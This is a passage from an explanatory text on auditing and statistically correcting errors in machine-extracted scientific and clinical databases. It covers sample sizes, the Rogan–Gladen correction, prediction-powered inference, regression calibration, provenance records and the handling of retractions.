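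Repairing a record saves the measurement only if the builders have correctly identified the error. In the simulation, shifting values by powers of ten brought 92% of them to within about 26% of the true value. The other 8% had a different error that looked like a misplaced decimal point. A correct value can look like a misplaced decimal point too, since an electro-optic coefficient can be ten or a hundred times its usual value in a strained film or near a temperature at which the crystal changes structure. The group therefore stores each repair as a proposal beside the original number.

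Holding a value keeps it out of training until someone decides whether to accept it. This is the safest choice when the check cannot distinguish an error from a discovery, but it can shrink the database considerably. Manoj's gate held 215 of the 816 candidates, or 26%. If nobody reviews the held values, the effect on a downstream model is the same as deleting them.

Down-weighting is useful when a model has to be trained before anyone can review the data. It gives an unusual material some influence, but it gives the same influence to every error with an equally high score. It also doesn't help users who sort the database by value, because a record with a weight of 0.01 still appears at the top of the list. Someone has to check the highest values against the source papers before anyone uses the database this way.

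## Sampling, statistical correction and record-keeping for whole databases

Checks on individual records always miss some errors. Checking a random sample can show roughly how many remain, and a statistical correction can remove much of their effect on a result, even if nobody finds the wrong records.

### How many records to check

Suppose people check n randomly chosen records and find that a share p of them is wrong. The 95% margin of error is about

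margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If 10% of the records are wrong, checking 100 of them gives a margin of error of 5.9 percentage points, and checking 400 gives 2.9. The size of the database hardly matters, so 400 records are about as informative for a database of 10 million as for one of 10,000.

Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, used this formula to plan an audit. They had turned 300,720 hospital discharge summaries into tables, using fixed rules for simple sections and language models for harder ones. They wanted a margin of error of 6 percentage points and cautiously assumed an accuracy of 80%, which gave 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2/0.06² ≈ 171 cases for each of ten sections. Three doctors compared the extracted items with the summaries. Accuracy ranged from 92.2% (± 3.8 points) for important test results to 99.8% (± 0.3) for allergies.

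The doctors judged about six items per case, and items from one document tend to be right or wrong together. If the correlation between them is 0.3, then 1,000 items carry as much information as 1,000/(1 + 5 × 0.3) = 400 independent ones. A margin of error calculated without accounting for this correlation is too narrow by a factor of about 1.6.

The team did not audit the rule-based extractions, because rules are deterministic and anyone can inspect them. But a faulty rule can repeat the same error across many summaries, so a small sample of these extractions would have been worth checking too.

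If an audit finds no errors at all, the formula gives a margin of zero, which can't be right. A better approach is to ask how high the error rate could be while still leaving a 5% chance of a clean sample. For 300 records,

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

If n random checks find no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A database of 300,000 records could therefore contain about 3,000 errors even if 300 random checks found none.

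Rare kinds of error are hard to measure precisely. *Dementia-R1* (2026), which describes a model that predicts the course of dementia from clinical notes, audited the extraction of three clinical scores twice. The first audit checked all three scores in the same 200 notes, and the second checked each score in a separate set of 200 notes. The second audit found three invented values among 600, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 0.1% and 1.5%. Both audits checked 200 values per score, so the second tested whether the first result would repeat, but on its own it was no more precise for any one score.

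### Separate samples for rare and extreme records

A random sample gives little information about a small group of records. If a database has 10,000 records and users mostly care about the 100 highest values, a random sample of 300 will contain about three of them. The highest values can also have a far higher error rate than the rest.

The solution is to sample each group separately and weight the results by group size. Suppose auditors check all 100 top records and find 50 errors, then check 300 of the other 9,900 and find 12. The error rate for the whole database is

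0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 4% ≈ 4.5%

Pooling the two samples without weights would give 62/400 = 15.5%, which describes neither the database nor its top records.

An accuracy figure alone is not enough to judge how well software extracts rare yes-or-no variables. If 1% of patients have a side effect, software that always answers "no" is 99% accurate but finds none of them. *Modern generative large language models in epilepsy care* warns that extraction errors can hide uncommon side effects even when the overall results look accurate, and recommends deliberately including difficult and rare cases in manual checks. *Development of a large language model clinical variable extraction pipeline* raises the same concern in a study of more than 6,000 patients with lymphoedema, swelling caused by poor drainage of fluid. Partway through the work, its researchers specifically checked the extracted data on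 two treatments, pneumatic pumps and compression wraps. They write that without this step, any link they found between these treatments and patients' outcomes would have been less reliable.

An audit is more useful if it also records the cause of each error. In the protocol for *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), a planned study of prostate cancer scans, reviewers will attribute each mismatch to an ambiguous source, a human annotator's mistake or an extraction error. A better prompt can fix only extraction errors, while ambiguous sources limit the accuracy of any method. The researchers will also flag every variable with an F1 below 0.80, then drop it, correct it by hand or test how much its errors change the results.

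### Correcting a total

Suppose software reads a large set of patient records and marks 10% of them as positive for some condition. A human check shows that it has a sensitivity of 0.90 (it marks 90% of true positives as positive) and a specificity of 0.95 (it marks 95% of true negatives as negative). If θ is the true share, the share marked positive is

0.10 = 0.90 × θ + 0.05 × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

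θ = (0.10 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05/0.85 ≈ 5.9%

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect tests. About 59 of 1,000 records are truly positive, and the software finds 53 of them. It also marks 47 of the 941 negative records as positive, so nearly half of its positives are false.

The corrected share depends heavily on the specificity. An estimate of specificity from 200 negative records has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.92 to 0.98. The corrected share would then range from 2.4% to 9.1%.

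The correction gives a more accurate total without identifying which records are wrong, so it helps in estimating how common a condition is but does not fix the labels that a downstream model trains on.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a more general method. It computes a result from all the machine-made values, measures the average error on a small human-checked sample, and subtracts it. For an average, the formula is

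estimate = (average of N machine values) − (average of machine value minus true value, over n checked records)

In the example above, suppose people check 1,000 random records. The software marks 100 as positive and the people find 59, so the average error is 4.1 points and the corrected share is 10% − 4.1% = 5.9%. The 95% margin is

1.96 × √(variance of the errors/n + variance of the machine values/N)

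N is usually huge, so the first term dominates. The method works well when the software's errors vary less than the true values do.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the two corrections mathematically and proved that prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance in large samples. Their formulas give these results for the example, with 1,000 checked records and 100,000 unchecked ones:

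| Method | Estimated share | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone, uncorrected | 10.0% | 0.2 |
| Human-checked records alone | 5.9% | 1.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.9% | 1.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5.9% | 1.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 5.9% | 1.1 |

The uncorrected result has by far the smallest margin of error and is the only wrong one. Rogan–Gladen does slightly worse here than using the human-checked records alone, because the software's sensitivity and specificity are themselves uncertain. The basic version of prediction-powered inference does barely better than the human-checked records alone, because false positives are nearly as common as true positives.

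The last row uses *PPI++* (2023), which multiplies the machine values by a weight between 0 (ignoring them) and 1 (using them fully). It calculates the weight from the data, so poor software cannot make the result worse than using the checked sample alone, as it could in the original method. In the example, PPI++ gives a result as precise as one from about 1,800 human-checked records alone.

Angelopoulos's group tested the method on proteins. Biologists wanted to know whether cells attach chemical groups more often to the parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. AlphaFold can predict which parts these are, but it makes mistakes. The group took 10,803 sites for which the answer was known and hid most of the answers. To detect the association, they needed 316 known answers with their method and 799 without AlphaFold. When they treated the predictions as facts, they overestimated the association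 and got a confidence interval that was far too narrow. Across six such tests, including ones on galaxies and deforestation, the method reduced the number of human labels needed by 15% to 60%.

These guarantees require the checked records to be a random sample of the same population. Records that reviewers picked because they looked suspicious qualify only if the analysis accounts for how they were chosen. The human answers must also be right, and the software must not have learned from the checked records. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) offers a variant for cases in which one small sample has to both train the software and correct it. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for the number of human labels a study needs, and warns that researchers who treat machine labels as true will plan for too few.

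The method's guarantee covers averages, medians, and linear and logistic regression, but not random forests or neural networks, which make up most of the downstream models in materials science. The method can still correct such a model's test score, because that score is an average. In the simulated literature of Manoj's group, errors in the test records nearly doubled the ordinary model's apparent error. Checking a random sample of those records would show the difference between the model's apparent and true error, apart from sampling error, without cleaning the rest.

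### Correcting a relationship

Errors in a model's inputs flatten its fitted relationships, as in the earlier example of ceramics whose strength appeared to rise by 8 MPa per 100 °C of firing temperature instead of 10. Researchers can correct this by regressing the true temperatures on the extracted ones in a checked sample, then dividing the flattened result by the slope. In that example the slope is 0.8, so an extra 100 °C in the database corresponds on average to a true difference of 80 °C, and the corrected rise is 8/0.8 = 10 MPa per 100 °C.

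*Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (Sondhi, 2026) extends this to survival studies with several extracted variables. Companies that sell medical data usually keep their human-checked sample private and publish only accuracy figures. Sondhi shows that two extraction pipelines with identical precision, recall and F1 can distort a study by different amounts, so these figures are not enough to correct its results. The supplier should also publish a table of slopes, one for each pair of true and extracted variables, and two tables describing their uncertainty. Buyers can then correct their own results without seeing any patient's checked record.

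Sondhi tested the correction on four variables in a simulation with 300 checked patients and 1,500 others. Before correction, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 4%, 94%, 4% and 50% of the runs. After correction, they contained it in 98%, 99%, 94% and 95%. The corrected intervals contained the true value less often when the errors followed a curved pattern that a single slope could not describe, with a low of 81% for one variable in the most extreme case. The method also assumes that extraction errors are unrelated to how long patients lived, and this assumption could be wrong if sicker patients have longer and more confusing notes. It does not correct for errors in the survival times themselves.

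### What correction costs

The largest practical test comes from social science. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, had 18 language models label texts for 37 tasks taken from published studies, such as identifying a writer's political position. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. Newer models would probably do better, but the study found that labelling accuracy explained little of the risk of a wrong conclusion. Results close to the threshold of statistical significance were the most likely to be wrong.

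Correction methods related to prediction-powered inference brought false positives down to the intended rate but increased the share of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because an uncorrected analysis of 100,000 machine labels has such narrow margins of error that it finds almost every real effect but also reports effects that do not exist. Using 100 human labels alone gave a false-positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30–40% for mixing human and machine labels without correction.

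Baumann and colleagues studied judgements about text rather than measured values, so these percentages don't apply to a conductivity database. But their results show that a small checked sample can be more useful than a very large unchecked one, particularly when a false discovery would have serious consequences.

### Records that a model cannot tell apart

Neither an audit of single values nor a correction for average error deals with missing conditions. Manoj and colleagues measure this problem with the indistinguishable fraction, Φ. They group records that share the same material, property, source paper and stored conditions. If the largest value in a group exceeds the smallest by more than 10%, every record in that group counts as indistinguishable:

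Φ = (number of records in groups whose values disagree)/(number of all records)

Suppose one paper on the garnet yields six records. At 25 °C, three samples have conductivities of 1.20, 0.40 and 0.41 mS/cm. At 60 °C, two samples have conductivities of 3.0 and 3.1 mS/cm, and at 100 °C there is only one sample. The values at 25 °C differ by up to a factor of three, so Φ = 3/6 = 50%. If the pipeline had also stored the sintering temperature, and the 1.20 came from a sample sintered at a higher temperature than the other two, the 25 °C group would split and Φ would fall to zero.

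With the first version of the data, the best single prediction a model can make between 0.40 and 1.20 on a logarithmic scale is 0.69, which differs from each value by a factor of 1.7.

The shares of conflicting electro-optic records given earlier, 39% and 72%, are values of Φ for two choices of fields. The group also calculated it for two others:

| Fields compared, besides material, coefficient and paper | Φ |
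|---|---|
| All recorded conditions and provenance fields | 39% |
| Temperature, strain, wavelength, and whether the crystal was clamped | 47% |
| The fields used in the group's own prediction model | 54% |
| Temperature and strain only | 72% |

Calculating Φ takes little work because it needs no gold standard, but the result is easy to misread. A wrong value can create a disagreement just as a missing condition can. Adding a meaningless field such as a row number would split every group and reduce Φ to zero without improving the data. A database with one record per paper also has a Φ of zero, whatever conditions it lacks. Manoj and colleagues therefore recommend reporting Φ with the list of fields and the precision against a gold standard. When Φ is high, they advise recovering the missing conditions, or calculating how the property changes with them, before mining more papers.

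### Storing how each value was obtained

The database entry that was 100 times too high came from someone's reading of an unclear unit, but users of the database saw only the final number. Wang and colleagues propose storing three layers of information for every value. For the garnet, they might look like this:

| Layer | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reported value | "1.2", under the heading "σ (mS/cm)" |
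| Physical meaning | Ionic conductivity, measured directly at 25 °C |
| Curation decision | Divided by 1,000 to convert to S/cm |

A user who suspects a unit error can use the first and third layers to check it in seconds and reverse it. Manoj and colleagues would also store, for each value, the source passage and the number of independent papers that support it.

Databases also need to label each value as a measurement, a calculation or a trained model's prediction, so that people can leave predictions out of a training set.

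Major biological databases already keep some records of how their annotations were produced. As Pop and colleagues described in March 2025, UniProt tags annotations with their evidence, and GenBank, the main American archive of DNA sequences, has codes that distinguish experimental from inferred annotations. InterPro, a database of protein families, prominently flags summaries written by language models. But archives such as GenBank check for errors only when data arrive, and submitters' reports of where their data came from are hard to verify. Pop and colleagues also say it is unclear whether people who build training sets routinely use the tags.

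### Passing on corrections and retractions

A correction has to reach every copy of the wrong value. In 2012, the software-annotated section of UniProt contained about 26.7 million descriptive sentences but only 8,131 distinct ones, according to Bell and colleagues. Each distinct sentence therefore appeared more than 3,000 times on average, so a single error could need correcting in thousands of entries.

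Bell's group could reconstruct the copying only because UniProt had kept nearly all of its old releases. Version histories matter more now that UniProt is removing tens of millions of entries, because a model may have been trained on records that the current release no longer contains. Manoj and colleagues recommend numbering each release and listing its changes, so that model builders can review them and retrain.

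To handle retractions, database builders could check their source articles against publishers' notices before each release, then withdraw or re-extract the affected records. Anyone with a copy of the database could make the same changes if they had kept the record identifiers. Inferred entries are harder to correct. Pop and colleagues argue that a database should store which records contributed to each inference, so that curators can withdraw the inference if one of them proves wrong. They knew of no practical system that records which studies used which version of a dataset.

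SemMedDB will receive no more updates, so the wrong triples in it will remain unless users fix their own copies.

A trained model has no individual entry to correct, but its builders can retrain it on the corrected data, which is the surest method but may be expensive. Estimating how much one record influenced a model's predictions is still difficult, as Pop and colleagues note. Builders who publish the release number and the identifiers of their training records at least let others check whether the model was trained on data from a withdrawn paper.

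### Standards for authors and database builders

Many errors would be easier to prevent in the original paper. Wang and colleagues propose a minimum standard for papers on ionic conductivity:

- Check every value quoted in the text against the plot or table.
- State exactly what each axis shows, such as ln(σT) or log₁₀(σ), and the unit of σ before any conversion.
- Use one unit throughout the paper.
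- Give the exact temperature instead of "room temperature", and state whether the value was measured, interpolated or fitted.
- Give the temperature range used to calculate the activation energy.

These rules target faults that the group found in real papers, but nobody has tested whether authors would follow them or how many errors the rules would prevent. Manoj and colleagues want journals to go further and ask authors to submit a machine-readable table of properties with each paper, which software could then check against physical rules. They note that a similar system already exists for data on the thermal properties of fluids and other materials.

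Database builders have their own standards to follow. TRIPOD-LLM is a checklist for medical studies that use language models. The completed version in *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement* (2026) includes the model's name and version, the dates the researchers ran it, its settings, and its output before and after processing. These details help others repeat an extraction, since commercial models change over time. However, the checklist does not measure accuracy, so a builder can complete every item even if the database contains many errors.

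Test sets deserve the most careful checking, because they are small and every later comparison depends on them. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* reports that a language model matched 83.8% of a radiotherapy department's routinely collected data. Human reviewers found that about 7.5% of the routine data was wrong, so even a perfect extractor would have scored only about 92.5%.

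### Why few databases have audits

Extracting data is now far cheaper than checking it. Schwethelm and colleagues spent €1,895 to process all 300,720 discharge summaries, or about 0.6 cents each. For their audit, doctors carried out 2,210 case reviews, covering under 1% of the summaries. If each review took five minutes and a doctor's time cost €60 an hour, the audit would have cost about €11,000, nearly six times as much as the extraction.

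The people who pay for an audit also gain little from it, because most of the benefit goes to later users. A database builder can advertise a large number of records, while an audit may produce an embarrassing error rate. Manoj and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Nithya Sambasivan and others, which found that organisations often value work on data less than work on models and that small data problems then grow into large failures. Pop and colleagues call for more funding to maintain public databases and for better training in handling data, because many users ignore information about where the data came from.

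Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on labelling social-science texts with language models and found that checking was similarly neglected. Of these papers, 85 recommended using the models, at least under some conditions, but more than half of those 85 did not address how to validate them. Only a few of the 93 mentioned that labelling errors could lead to false conclusions in later analyses.

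Manoj and colleagues argue for openness and published an unusually frank account of the errors in their own database. However, they have not released their audit scripts, and other researchers have to ask them for the records.
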